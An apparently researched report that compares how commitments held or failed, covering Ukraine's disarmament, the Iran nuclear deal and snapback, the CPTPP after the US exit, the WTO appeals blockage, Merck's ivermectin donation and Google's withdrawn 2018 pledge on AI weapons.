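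Britain and the United States arguably kept their own promises in both years, because they had promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to defend them. Ukraine had wanted Russia to be bound by the same promises. Because Russia was the signatory most likely to attack, its promise was the memorandum's main protection.

### Whether Ukraine had a real alternative

Many analysts think Ukraine gave up less than it seems, because it could never have used the weapons. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues that the arsenal could not deter anyone because Russia kept command and control of it. According to an official American history quoted by the institute, there was no dispute at the time that Moscow held the authority to launch.

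*The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025) discusses a history of Ukraine's disarmament by Harvard researcher Mariana Budjeryn and includes her reply. Only the Russian president had the briefcase and code needed to launch the nuclear missiles in Ukraine. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, asked for a "blocking button" to stop a launch, but his specialists couldn't make one. He and the Ukrainian commander of the missile army shared a spoken code, and the commander was not supposed to carry out a launch order without it. So Kravchuk could prevent a launch if the commander was loyal, but he couldn't order one.

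In the autumn of 1993 American diplomats learned to their surprise that Ukrainian troops alone were guarding the stored warheads. Budjeryn had written that Moscow controlled the central storage sites, but in her reply to Pifer and colleagues she accepts that this was wrong. Ukraine therefore had physical possession of the warheads for several years, and American officials thought it might also have the technical ability to take over launch authority. But the Russians had removed the firing devices from the stored warheads as a precaution.

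Even with working launch codes, Ukraine would have struggled to keep a nuclear force for long. It had uranium mines but couldn't enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel, so it couldn't have replaced the warheads as they aged. Its plans for an enrichment plant got no further than a feasibility study. It would also have lost most of its Western aid during a severe economic contraction. Budjeryn says that a Ukraine that had kept the weapons "would not be the same country it is today but with nuclear weapons".

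The objection is therefore strong against the claim that Ukraine gave up a working deterrent, but much weaker against the claim that it gave up something valuable. The United States and Russia paid in fuel, cash and cancelled debt to get the warheads out, and three presidents spent a good deal of time on it. Ukraine could have used that bargaining power to seek stronger terms, such as a treaty or stated penalties, although the American refusal in 1993 suggests it would not have got a guarantee. Nobody in the negotiations expected the war. Pifer thinks the outcome could have been quite different if Ukraine's leaders had seriously believed that Russia might invade.

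By 2014 Ukraine had lost the bargaining power its nuclear warheads once gave it. It could have left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows withdrawal on three months' notice, but it had no warheads to reclaim and no means of making new ones. It would have lost Western support by withdrawing, with no benefit for many years.

In *Assurances Are Not Guarantees*, Hoffman argues that this failure should end the use of security assurances to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. He also notes that Belarus and Kazakhstan accepted the same terms on the same day. Russia has invaded neither, but that is weak evidence that the assurances work, because both had better relations with Russia from the start. Ukrainians have reached a conclusion similar to Hoffman's. According to Just Security, an American legal journal, they are very reluctant to accept any peace with Russia without a security mechanism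 stronger than the memorandum.

### What Iran gave up in 2015, and what it kept

To make fuel or a bomb from uranium, a state has to *enrich* it, or raise its share of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains 0.7%, most power reactors use 3–5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. Enrichment gets easier as it goes on. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about seven of uranium-235. Ignoring losses, a plant has to remove about 809 of the other atoms to reach 3.67%, another 156 to reach 20%, another 23 to reach 60%, and only about four more to reach 90%. Limits on enrichment and on the stockpile therefore determine how quickly a state could make a bomb.

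Iran has always denied wanting a nuclear weapon. On 14 July 2015 it reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The Security Council endorsed the deal unanimously six days later (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015). For fifteen years Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, measured as uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants use. For ten years it would enrich with only about 5,000 centrifuges, all of an old type. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would check that Iran kept to these limits. American officials estimated that the limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

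Iran carried out its commitments first. It removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, shipped more than 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. The IAEA confirmed this on 16 January 2016, and the UN, the EU and the United States lifted or suspended their nuclear sanctions the same day.

Only the step at the reactor was difficult to undo. Iran put the surplus centrifuges into storage under IAEA seals, and it still had the mines, plants and trained engineers to make more enriched uranium. Critics in Washington considered this and the expiry dates the deal's main weaknesses. For Iran it was insurance, since it could rebuild most of what it had given up if the sanctions came back.

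### Relief that one government could end

Although seven states and the EU took part in the Iran deal, the sanctions relief depended mostly on the United States. Its important sanctions on Iran were *secondary* sanctions, which punish foreigners for trading with the targeted country. If a Korean refinery bought Iranian oil, its bank could lose access to the American financial system, and no large bank can do without dollars. European governments could lift their own sanctions and encourage trade, but they couldn't protect a bank from losing its dollar business.

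Congress had written the sanctions on Iran into law and was not going to repeal them for the nuclear deal. President Obama could only waive them for a few months at a time, so he and his successors had to keep renewing the waivers for as long as the deal lasted. The United States promised to seek repeal by about 2023, but until then a president could end the relief by letting the waivers expire. Obama had not submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty because it would not have passed.

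In March 2015, four months before the nuclear deal, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next US president could revoke such an agreement at once. Iran accepted the risk, probably because sanctions were hurting it badly and because it could resume enrichment if the United States left the deal.

President Trump left the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. He objected that its limits on Iran's nuclear program would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or the armed groups Iran supports abroad. According to the encyclopedia article *United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231*, the IAEA was still certifying that Iran complied, and did so again in February 2019. The deal had no exit clause, so leaving it was defection rather than withdrawal, although American officials maintained that a non-binding political arrangement didn't need such a clause.

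The United States reimposed the sanctions in two stages, in August and November 2018. At first it allowed eight governments to keep importing some Iranian oil, but it ended those exceptions in May 2019. Iran was exporting about 2.5 million barrels a day in the spring of 2018. By the middle of 2019, most estimates were below half a million. Exports later recovered, mainly through discounted sales to small Chinese refineries that had little business in dollars to lose.

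### Europe's attempt to replace the relief

European governments wanted to keep the deal going, so the EU updated a law to forbid European companies from obeying the American sanctions. The companies left Iran anyway because the American market was worth far more to them. The French energy company Total gave up a large gas project there in 2018.

In January 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up INSTEX, a company meant to let Europe and Iran trade without sending money between them. Suppose a German firm sells medicine to Iran, and an Italian firm buys Iranian pistachios. Through INSTEX, the Italian buyer would pay the German seller. In Iran, a matching company would arrange for the medicine's importer to pay the pistachio farmer. No bank would have to transfer money to or from Iran, so the United States would have no payment to block.

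INSTEX needed trade to be roughly equal in both directions, but without oil Iran had little to sell to Europe. Its founders left oil out because they feared American sanctions, and limited the scheme to goods such as food and medicine, which the United States already exempted. INSTEX completed one transaction, a shipment of medical supplies in March 2020 worth about half a million euros, and its owners closed it in 2023. European governments had been willing to keep their promise, but they did not control the trade they had promised.

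### Iran's steps back

Iran kept to the limits for a year after the United States left the deal. On 8 May 2019 it announced that it would stop observing some of them and would go further in 60 days unless the other parties protected it from the sanctions. It cited a passage in the deal under which it could treat new sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments "in whole or in part", and said it would reverse each step if sanctions relief resumed.

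The table shows what IAEA inspectors found as Iran exceeded the limits. They measured the stockpile by the weight of the uranium alone, so the 300 kg limit corresponds to about 203 kg. The last figure is from La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

| Date | Highest level of enrichment | Stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | 4.5% | Just over the limit |
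| February 2020 | 4.5% | 1,021 kg in total, five times the limit |
| January 2021 | 20% | |
| April 2021 | 60% | |
| November 2022 | 60% | 62 kg at 60% |
| November 2024 | 60% | 182 kg at 60% |
| June 2025 | 60% | 440.9 kg at 60% |

These breaches put pressure on the other parties. In 2021 and 2022 the Biden administration negotiated over returning to the deal. Iran's demands included a guarantee that no later president would leave it again. American negotiators replied, accurately, that they couldn't give one. Iran was being asked to give up a much larger stockpile for relief that might last only until the next election, and the talks failed.

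Iran could reverse its concessions, which gave it bargaining power that Ukraine lacked in 2014. But reversing them did not restore its oil sales, and the resulting stockpile alarmed even the governments that had opposed the American exit. Each step Iran took to pressure the United States was also a breach that the other parties could punish.

### How snapback worked

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal expected that Iran might cheat, so the United States and its allies wanted a way to restore UN sanctions quickly. The Security Council normally needs nine of its fifteen votes to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. Russia or China might well have done so to protect Iran.

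The solution, known as *snapback*, was to make the Council vote on continuing sanctions relief instead of on restoring sanctions. Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, the old sanctions resolutions ended once the IAEA had confirmed Iran's first steps. Any state in the deal could then notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another. The Council had to vote within 30 days on a resolution to continue the relief, and if it failed, the old sanctions came back automatically. The United States, Britain or France could therefore bring the sanctions back with a veto, even if Russia voted to keep them off.

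Snapback protected the other parties well against Iran, but Iran had no comparable protection against them. Iran could also formally send the notification that triggered snapback, but this would only restore the sanctions on itself. The deal had no procedure to force an American president to sign a waiver, or to compensate Iran if he didn't. Iran could complain to a commission of the parties and, if that failed, stop performing, which would give the others grounds for snapback.

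The United States tried to use snapback to restore UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal. It argued that the Security Council resolution named it as a participant, and that leaving the political deal did not affect the right this gave it. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected, including Britain and France, and the Council treated the US notification as having no effect.

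Britain, France and Germany had a better claim to use snapback, since they had never left the deal. They had to act before 18 October 2025, when the resolution, including snapback, was due to expire, ten years after the parties adopted the deal. By the summer of 2025 Iran's stockpile was far over the limit. In June Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran then restricted inspections. On 28 August the three governments notified the Council. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but Iran's response did not satisfy them.

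On 19 September, only four Council members voted to continue the sanctions relief. Russia and China then proposed postponing the sanctions to 18 April 2026 to allow more time for diplomacy, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). Their draft failed on 26 September. The sanctions returned the following night, New York time, including an arms embargo and a demand that Iran stop enriching uranium. The EU restored its own sanctions on oil and banking within days.

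Iran, Russia and China say that none of this was valid. In a letter, Iran's Foreign Ministry argues that the three European governments skipped the deal's dispute procedure, and that their notification had no more legal effect than the American one of 2020. The procedural point is arguable, since the three had begun that procedure in January 2020 but never completed it. The comparison with 2020 is weaker, because the Council had rejected the American notification on the ground that the United States had left the deal.

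The procedure worked as intended, and no veto stopped it, but it did not restore the limits on Iran's programme that it was meant to protect. American sanctions had already done most of the economic damage, so the threat of more had limited effect. Once the three governments carried out that threat, Iran had less reason than before to cooperate.

### Iran in late 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran and its nuclear sites again on 28 February 2026, killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* describes the 2015 agreement as defunct. IAEA inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026 but have not seen the other main sites since June 2025. Also in September 2026, the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, for failing to comply with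 its nuclear obligations.

IAEA inspectors no longer know where Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% is. The agency estimates it would be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors also have no access to an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025, the day before the first bombing. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. However, the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that he had seen no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged sites.

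On 15 November a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors would not return to those sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions were met. He suspected the inspectors mainly wanted to find out how well the American weapons had worked. Four days later, at a meeting of the agency's board, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

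If the missing uranium survived the bombing, it is probably the most valuable thing Iran has left to bargain with. In 2015 Iran could ship its stockpile to Russia knowing that its centrifuges could produce more. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants, so Iran could not easily replace the uranium now. If it shipped the uranium abroad under a new deal, it would be making a concession much closer to Ukraine's, and any American sanctions relief in return could again depend on waivers that a later president might refuse to sign.

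## The Pacific trade pact that survived the United States' exit

In January 2017, the United States withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement it had signed with eleven other countries. The others carried on and brought a slightly altered version into force within two years. By contrast, when the United States left the Iran deal in 2018, the remaining members couldn't keep it working.

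### How the agreement came to depend on one signatory

The idea for the pact came from Singapore, Chile, Brunei and New Zealand, small countries that had their own free trade agreement from 2006 and hoped to build a larger one around it. According to *The TPP* (Schott 2018), they wanted the United States to join for its military presence in the region as well as its market. Twelve countries, which produced almost 40% of the world's output, signed the pact on 4 February 2016. By then the United States had become the lead architect, and the text closely followed earlier US trade agreements.

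Members would remove most tariffs on each other's goods and follow common rules on matters such as foreign investment, patents and state-owned companies. Under Article 30.5, in Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*, the treaty would take effect 60 days after all twelve countries had ratified it. If some had not done so within two years of signing, it could take effect without them, as long as it had been ratified by at least six countries that together produced at least 85% of the group's output in 2013.

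The table applies this test to 2014 output, using figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) Countries*. The 2013 shares were slightly different.

| Signatory | Output ($ billion) | Share of the group's output | Share left without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17,419 | 62.1% | 37.9% |
| Japan | 4,616 | 16.5% | 83.5% |
| Canada | 1,789 | 6.4% | 93.6% |
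| Australia | 1,444 | 5.1% | 94.9% |
| Mexico | 1,283 | 4.6% | 95.4% |
| The other seven together | 1,495 | 5.3% | 94.7% |

Without the United States, the other eleven countries had less than half the economic output required for the agreement to take effect. Japan was the only other country that could block it alone, and only by a narrow margin. Any six of the seven smallest economies could have stayed out together without blocking it.

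Japan had proposed the 85% rule, as Inside Trade's *TPP Countries Move Toward Japanese Proposal On Entry Into Force* (2015) reported. The rule probably appealed to governments that were about to expose their farmers and state-owned companies to foreign competition, largely in return for access to the American market. Under the rule, they would not have to make those concessions unless the United States joined.

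Once in force, the treaty would have been much harder to stop, because any member could leave on six months' notice and the agreement would continue for the rest. The United States would therefore have done less damage by ratifying the treaty and leaving a year later than it did by never ratifying.

Many members of the US Congress opposed the agreement, and in 2016 Congress never took up the legislation to implement it. Donald Trump had campaigned against the agreement, and on 23 January 2017, three days into his presidency, he withdrew the American signature. This defection was lawful because the United States had not ratified the treaty.

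### How the other eleven carried on

At first, several governments assumed the agreement was dead. Malaysia's prime minister, Najib Razak, said in November 2016 that it would not proceed without the United States (The Edge Malaysia, *PM says TPP agreement cannot come into force without the US' involvement*, 2016). When Trump withdrew, Japan's government called the agreement meaningless without American participation and hoped to change his mind (Millennium Post, *TPP is meaningless without US participation*).

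Chile led at first, hosting a meeting in Viña del Mar in March 2017. In May, shortly before ministers were due to meet in Hanoi, the eleven remaining countries were still divided. According to VOV's *Ministers of 11 TPP member countries to meet in Hanoi*, some saw little benefit without American customers. Canada and Mexico were afraid of annoying Trump, who was about to renegotiate their trade agreement with the United States. Only Japan and New Zealand had ratified the original treaty.

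Japan then took the lead. Its prime minister, Shinzo Abe, wanted foreign competition to help him push through economic reforms at home. Seven of the eleven remaining countries were also negotiating a rival agreement, the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which included China. Schott argues that they needed the Pacific agreement as a counterweight to Chinese commercial pressure.

In November 2017 the eleven remaining countries agreed on a revised treaty, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), and signed it in Chile on 8 March 2018. The treaty is short because it incorporates most of the old text by reference. The countries left their promised tariff cuts almost unchanged. If they had reopened the cuts, each country could have tried to withdraw concessions it had made to gain access to the American market.

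The eleven remaining members suspended 22 provisions, mostly ones that the United States had demanded and many of the others disliked. One had given drug companies a period in which rivals could not rely on their test data to get competing products approved. Others concerned lawsuits by foreign investors against governments, express delivery services and the illegal wildlife trade. The eleven had accepted these terms to get a deal with the United States, so they had little reason to keep them once it left. But they did not delete them. According to the Canada Gazette's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* (2020), the suspensions last until the members agree to end them, so they can offer the provisions again if the United States wants to return.

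The eleven remaining countries also dropped the output test. Under Article 3, which the NUS Centre for International Law in Singapore reproduces, the new agreement would start 60 days after six signatories, or half of them if that was fewer, had ratified it. It could therefore start without any five of the eleven, even if Japan was one of them. On the 2014 figures, the six smallest economies, with 11% of the eleven's combined output, could have started it on their own.

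Mexico, Japan, Singapore, New Zealand and Canada ratified the agreement first. Australia became the sixth on 31 October 2018, and the agreement took effect for those six on 30 December. It took effect for Vietnam two weeks later, and for Peru, Malaysia, Chile and Brunei between 2021 and 2023.

ICTSD's *Australia, Canada, New Zealand Ratify CPTPP* (2018) describes several ratifications that October, as governments tried to be among the first to benefit. If Japan lowers its tariff on Australian beef, for example, Canadian ranchers lose sales in Japan until Canada ratifies too. Each new member therefore raises the cost of waiting for the others, the opposite of a run, in which each exit encourages more exits.

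### What the agreement was worth without the United States

*Going It Alone in the Asia-Pacific* (Petri, Plummer and colleagues, 2017) estimated, in 2015 dollars, how much each version of the pact would add to yearly incomes by 2030, when it would be fully in effect.

| | With the United States | Without the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The other eleven | $334 billion (2.2% of output) | $158 billion (1.0%) |
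| United States | $131 billion (0.5%) | −$2 billion (0.0%) |
| World | $492 billion (0.4%) | $147 billion (0.1%) |

The American exit therefore cut the eleven's expected gain by more than half, but the remainder was still worth having. *Actual and potential trade agreements in the Asia Pacific* used a separate model and also estimated that the exit cut their gains by about half. A research school in Singapore was less optimistic, forecasting a gain of 0.4% of the eleven's combined output (RSIS, 2017). These forecasts all depend heavily on how much the modellers think trade will respond to changes in regulations, which are harder to measure than tariffs.

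The US International Trade Commission estimated that the agreement would raise American output by only 0.15%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP)*. A president who disliked the agreement could therefore give it up without much visible economic damage at home.

The loss also fell unevenly on the eleven. Australia, Canada, Chile, Mexico, Peru and Singapore already had free trade agreements with the United States, and they kept that access when it left the pact. Mexican factories may even have been better off in one respect, because Vietnamese clothing and Japanese cars would not get new access to the American market. Japan, Malaysia, Vietnam, New Zealand and Brunei had no such agreements, so they lost the most access, but they still stood to gain from trade with the other members. RSIS estimated the benefit to Vietnam at 1.1% of its output.

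It's hard to tell from trade figures whether these forecasts were right. Canada's embassy in Costa Rica says Canadian exports to the other members grew 76% between 2021 and 2025, according to La Nación's *Así reaccionaron países del Acuerdo Transpacífico tras la decisión de Costa Rica*. Part of that growth is inflation, and the 2025 total may include exports to Britain, which was not a member in 2021.

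### Members and applicants in late 2026

Britain joined on 15 December 2024, bringing the pact back to twelve members. The New Zealand Government's *New Zealand welcomes Costa Rica joining CPTPP* (2026) puts their share of world output at just over 15%.

Costa Rica was supposed to become the thirteenth member. It finished negotiating in May 2026 and planned to sign in November, but its new president, Laura Fernández, shelved the agreement on 28 October and dismissed her trade minister. La Nación's *Esta es la carta con la que Costa Rica comunicó decisión* (2026) prints the formal refusal, dated 13 November. Fernández said the trade ministry had not kept Costa Rican producers informed, which the ministry denied. Losing one small applicant did not affect the agreement among the existing members.

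Eight other governments are trying to join. At a meeting in Hanoi on 27 November, the members agreed to open accession talks with Indonesia, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates and to speed up those with Uruguay. They will also set up a small support office, temporarily in Japan, and hope to largely finish updating the agreement by mid-2027, according to VietnamPlus' *CPTPP charts new course for development following 11th Commission Meeting* (2026). China and Taiwan applied in September 2021, and Ecuador and Ukraine have also applied, but none of the four has begun accession talks.

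New members need unanimous approval, so any member can keep an applicant out, but it can't use that veto to stop the agreement from working for current members.

### The court that one member could stop

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which oversees trade rules for most of the world, gave each member a more dangerous kind of veto. When one member accuses another of breaking the rules, a panel decides the case. The losing side can appeal to the Appellate Body, which should have seven judges, three of whom hear each case. Judges serve four-year terms, and members appoint them by consensus, so a single country can block every appointment.

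From 2017 the United States blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's appeals body, complaining that the judges had exceeded their powers and created obligations that governments had never agreed to. The sitting judges' terms ran out one by one, and by December 2019 only one judge was left, too few to hear an appeal. The United States did not need to leave the WTO or persuade any other member to support it.

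This also damaged the earlier stage of the process. A panel's ruling isn't binding while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can stop the case by appealing "into the void", meaning to a body with no judges.

In June 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 130 members, proposed for the 98th time that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. According to the WTO's *Panel to review Indian measures on solar, IT goods*, the United States replied that the proposal did not address its concerns. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reports that the United States has since refused for the 100th time.

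In 2020 some WTO members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. It uses an existing WTO rule that lets two governments send a dispute to arbitration. The participants promise not to appeal disputes with each other to the WTO's non-functioning Appellate Body, and arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten hear their appeals. According to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*, the arrangement had 62 participants by September 2026, which together account for 60.4% of world trade. They include the European Union, China, Japan and Britain, but not the United States.

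That percentage overstates how much of the old system the arrangement has replaced, because the arrangement covers a dispute only if both sides belong to it. If countries traded with participants and outsiders in proportion to their size, both sides would be participants in about 36% of world trade (0.604 × 0.604). An outsider can make an arrangement for a single case only if the other side agrees, as the European Union did with Indonesia in a dispute over palm oil.

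The arrangement had resolved two appeals by March 2026, while the Appellate Body had decided more than a hundred before it stopped. In *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, argues that the arrangement should be judged by its participants' promise to accept a binding result, not by the number of appeals. She has a point, since governments that can't escape a ruling have more reason to settle early. Members also still use the panels. In two years they brought 22 new cases, accepted five panel rulings without appeal, and settled eight disputes themselves. But the arrangement can't produce a binding ruling against the United States unless the United States agrees.

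### Why the trade agreement survived

The eleven remaining countries could still give each other much of what they had wanted. Japan can cut its tariff on Australian beef, and Australia can open its market to Japanese goods, whatever the United States does. They also had a finished text, so they didn't need another six years of negotiation. And because the original agreement had never taken effect, they could write a new rule for when it would do so without American consent. WTO members did not have that freedom, since changing how they appoint judges would normally also require consensus.

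The remaining members couldn't replace access to the American market, especially for Japan, the largest economy among them without an American trade agreement. The small countries that began the project also failed to tie the United States more closely to the region. Schott thinks the American exit had the opposite effect, by making governments there doubt whether the United States was a reliable partner.

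A sceptic might reply that trade agreements are an easy case, because the eleven wanted access to the United States' market but never needed it to refrain from anything. Their smaller agreement still worked without it, but a ban on nuclear testing loses much of its value to the other members if the country with the largest arsenal starts testing again. The Appellate Body's history supports this objection. WTO members wanted rulings that would restrain the United States as well as each other, and the substitute has not provided them.

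The objection seems right about how far the example applies, but the agreement's survival wasn't automatic. The eleven had to change the entry rule and agree on what to suspend, and the United States had to not interfere. Canada and Mexico sent most of their exports to the United States and were already worried about provoking Trump. If he had made their access to the American market conditional on staying out of the new agreement, they would probably have stayed out. The remaining nine could still have started it under the new rule, but without two of the eleven's four largest economies.

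## Two company pledges: Merck's free medicine and Google's rule on weapons

Companies also make unilateral commitments that others come to depend on. In 1987 the American drug company Merck promised to give away a medicine against river blindness for as long as people needed it, and it still gives it away. In 2018 Google promised not to develop artificial intelligence (AI) for weapons, but it dropped the promise in 2025.

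### A drug without paying customers

River blindness, or onchocerciasis, comes from a parasitic worm that blackflies spread near rivers. The disease causes severe itching and can lead to blindness, and some communities abandoned fertile land to escape it. In the 1970s Merck discovered ivermectin, which was first used to treat animals. Trials with the World Health Organization (WHO) from 1982 to 1985 showed that it was also safe and effective for people, who need only one dose a year.

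Merck first tried to sell ivermectin, its drug for river blindness. According to Coyne and Berk's 2001 World Bank paper, *The Mectizan (Ivermectin) Donation Program for Riverblindness*, the company proposed a price of $3, which the patients could not afford. It then looked for a government or international organization to pay, but found none willing to, even at $1. By then many people knew about the drug, so abandoning it would have damaged Merck's image. The company reportedly decided to donate it without estimating the total cost or looking into tax deductions.

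Merck announced the donation on 21 October 1987, promising "as much as needed for as long as needed". *The case of ivermectin* (Sturchio, 2001) quotes Merck's chairman as promising to help bring the disease "under control as a public health problem". The aim is now to stop transmission altogether, which takes longer. Merck could have argued at some point that the disease was under control and its promise fulfilled, but it accepted the harder goal.

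### How the donation works

Merck pays to make the tablets, ship them to the port of entry and clear them through customs, according to *The Contributions of Onchocerciasis Control and Elimination Programs*. It doesn't choose who receives them. Health ministries and charities apply to the Mectizan Donation Program, named after Merck's brand of ivermectin and based at a non-profit organization in Atlanta. An independent committee of seven experts advises on the applications. By 2001 applicants had to make a promise too, because the committee was refusing to supply organizations that would not commit to distributing the drug for at least five years.

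Village volunteers hand out most of the tablets. The main African programme had about 700,000 volunteers by 2014, according to *Economic evaluations of onchocerciasis interventions* (Turner, Walker and colleagues, 2019).

In 1998 Merck extended the donation to lymphatic filariasis, or elephantiasis, another parasitic worm disease, in Yemen and the African countries where the two diseases overlap. Patients there take ivermectin together with albendazole, which the British company GSK donates. In 2017 Merck added up to 100 million treatments a year for a three-drug therapy against lymphatic filariasis. Unlike the original promise, this one had a limit and an end date, originally 2025 and now 2030.

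The programme treated about 25 million people a year in 2001, and in 2024 it approved 406 million treatments for the two diseases, according to the Mectizan Donation Program's *Mectizan donation metrics*. Lawrence (2022), in *The Mectizan Donation Program Celebrates 35 Years*, put the total at 4.6 billion approved treatments, and approvals in 2023 and 2024 alone bring it to well over five billion. By 2026 Merck had shipped more than 14 billion tablets to 62 countries and territories, according to Wuresah, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Implications of global health funding patterns*.

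WHO has verified that five countries are free of river blindness: Colombia (2013), Ecuador (2014), Mexico (2015), Guatemala (2016) and Niger (2025). Ivermectin was only part of the effort. Niger also sprayed insecticide against blackflies from 1976 to 1989, before giving out ivermectin and albendazole from 2008 to 2019. Together these measures cut the share of people infected from about 60% to 0.02%, according to allAfrica's *Niger Becomes Africa's First Country to Eliminate River Blindness*. In 2024 at least 252 million people still needed treatment for river blindness, and about 172 million received it.

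### What the donation costs Merck

Merck values each tablet at $1.50, or about $4.20 for an average treatment of 2.8 tablets. Turner and colleagues calculate that the 2.7 billion treatments donated by the time they wrote were worth between $4 billion and $11 billion, depending on the value assumed for each treatment. But these are estimates of the drug's value, and Merck keeps its production costs secret.

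Other manufacturers' prices give one estimate of the cost. Turner and colleagues cite a study that put the price of a generic treatment at about 78 cents. At that price, the tablets Merck donated from 2005 to 2011 would have cost about $600 million, compared with a stated value of $3.8 billion, and tax deductions could have reduced the net cost to around $180 million. Turner and colleagues warn that generic prices may be misleading because some cheap versions are of poor quality and free tablets push prices down.

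American tax law lets a company deduct more than the cost of goods it donates to the ill or needy. According to a teaching case from Johnson & Wales University, the deduction is the cost plus half the difference between the cost and the market price, up to twice the cost. For a tablet that costs 10 cents to make and would sell for $1.50, the formula gives 80 cents, but the maximum is 20 cents. At the 35% corporate tax rate that applied until 2017, that deduction saves 7 cents, so the tablet costs the company 3 cents. At the same proportion, donated goods that cost $600 million to make would cost the company $180 million after the tax saving.

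The corporate rate has been 21% since 2018, so the deduction saves only 4.2 cents and the same tablet costs 5.8 cents, almost twice as much as before. Merck still kept its original promise and extended the newer one in 2025. This gives some support to its 2010 policy statement, quoted by Knowledge Ecology International, that the deduction was "not the primary driver" of its donations.

### Why the promise has lasted

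The donation costs Merck little relative to its size. At 78 cents each, the 406 million treatments approved in 2024 would cost about $317 million before tax, or half a percent of Merck's sales that year. Merck has no real sales to lose, because the patients can't pay and the human drug doesn't compete with the veterinary one. Giving ivermectin away doesn't benefit rival drug companies either, so keeping the promise doesn't put Merck at a disadvantage.

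Merck also gets something in return. Coyne and Berk list awards, better staff morale and shareholder approval, and report criticism that people have exaggerated the company's sacrifice. They add that an open-ended promise gives Merck a reason to help eliminate the disease quickly, since Merck's costs end when the disease does.

If Merck stopped donating the drug, health ministries, charities and WHO would soon notice, because communities expect tablets every year. They would also have good reason to complain. Delivering a treatment costs about 50 cents, and buying the drug would add 78 cents, more than doubling the cost.

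The wording of the promise may also have helped. GSK has made two promises about albendazole, one open-ended and one for a fixed period. It promised to supply the drug against lymphatic filariasis until the disease is no longer a public health problem, and that promise stands. For intestinal worms in children, it offered up to 200 million tablets a year until 2025, and then only up to 100 million a year from 2026 to 2030. GSK could halve this offer without breaking its promise because the earlier offer had expired. The reduction may matter less than it seems, since the amount GSK sends depends on what countries request.

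### Google's list of 2018

Project Maven was a US Department of Defense programme that used AI to analyse video from drones. Google worked on it, and in 2018 thousands of its employees protested. The company decided not to renew its contract. That June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles, which included a list of four "AI applications we will not pursue":

1. technologies likely to cause overall harm;
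2. weapons and other technologies mainly meant to injure people;
3. surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
4. technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google qualified its pledge by saying that it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training, and that it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned.

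*Google revises AI principles lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications* points out that the promise set Google apart from Amazon and Microsoft. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications. But Google didn't give up defence work, and in 2022 it won a share of the replacement contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

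### How the list disappeared

Google removed the whole list on 4 February 2025. Tiku and De Vynck's *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that it was still online on 30 January. When journalists asked about the change, a spokesperson referred them to a company blog post that did not mention the old promises, according to The Star's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025).

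The post argued that democracies should lead in developing AI, and companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on it, including for national security. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Google also wanted good relations with the new government.

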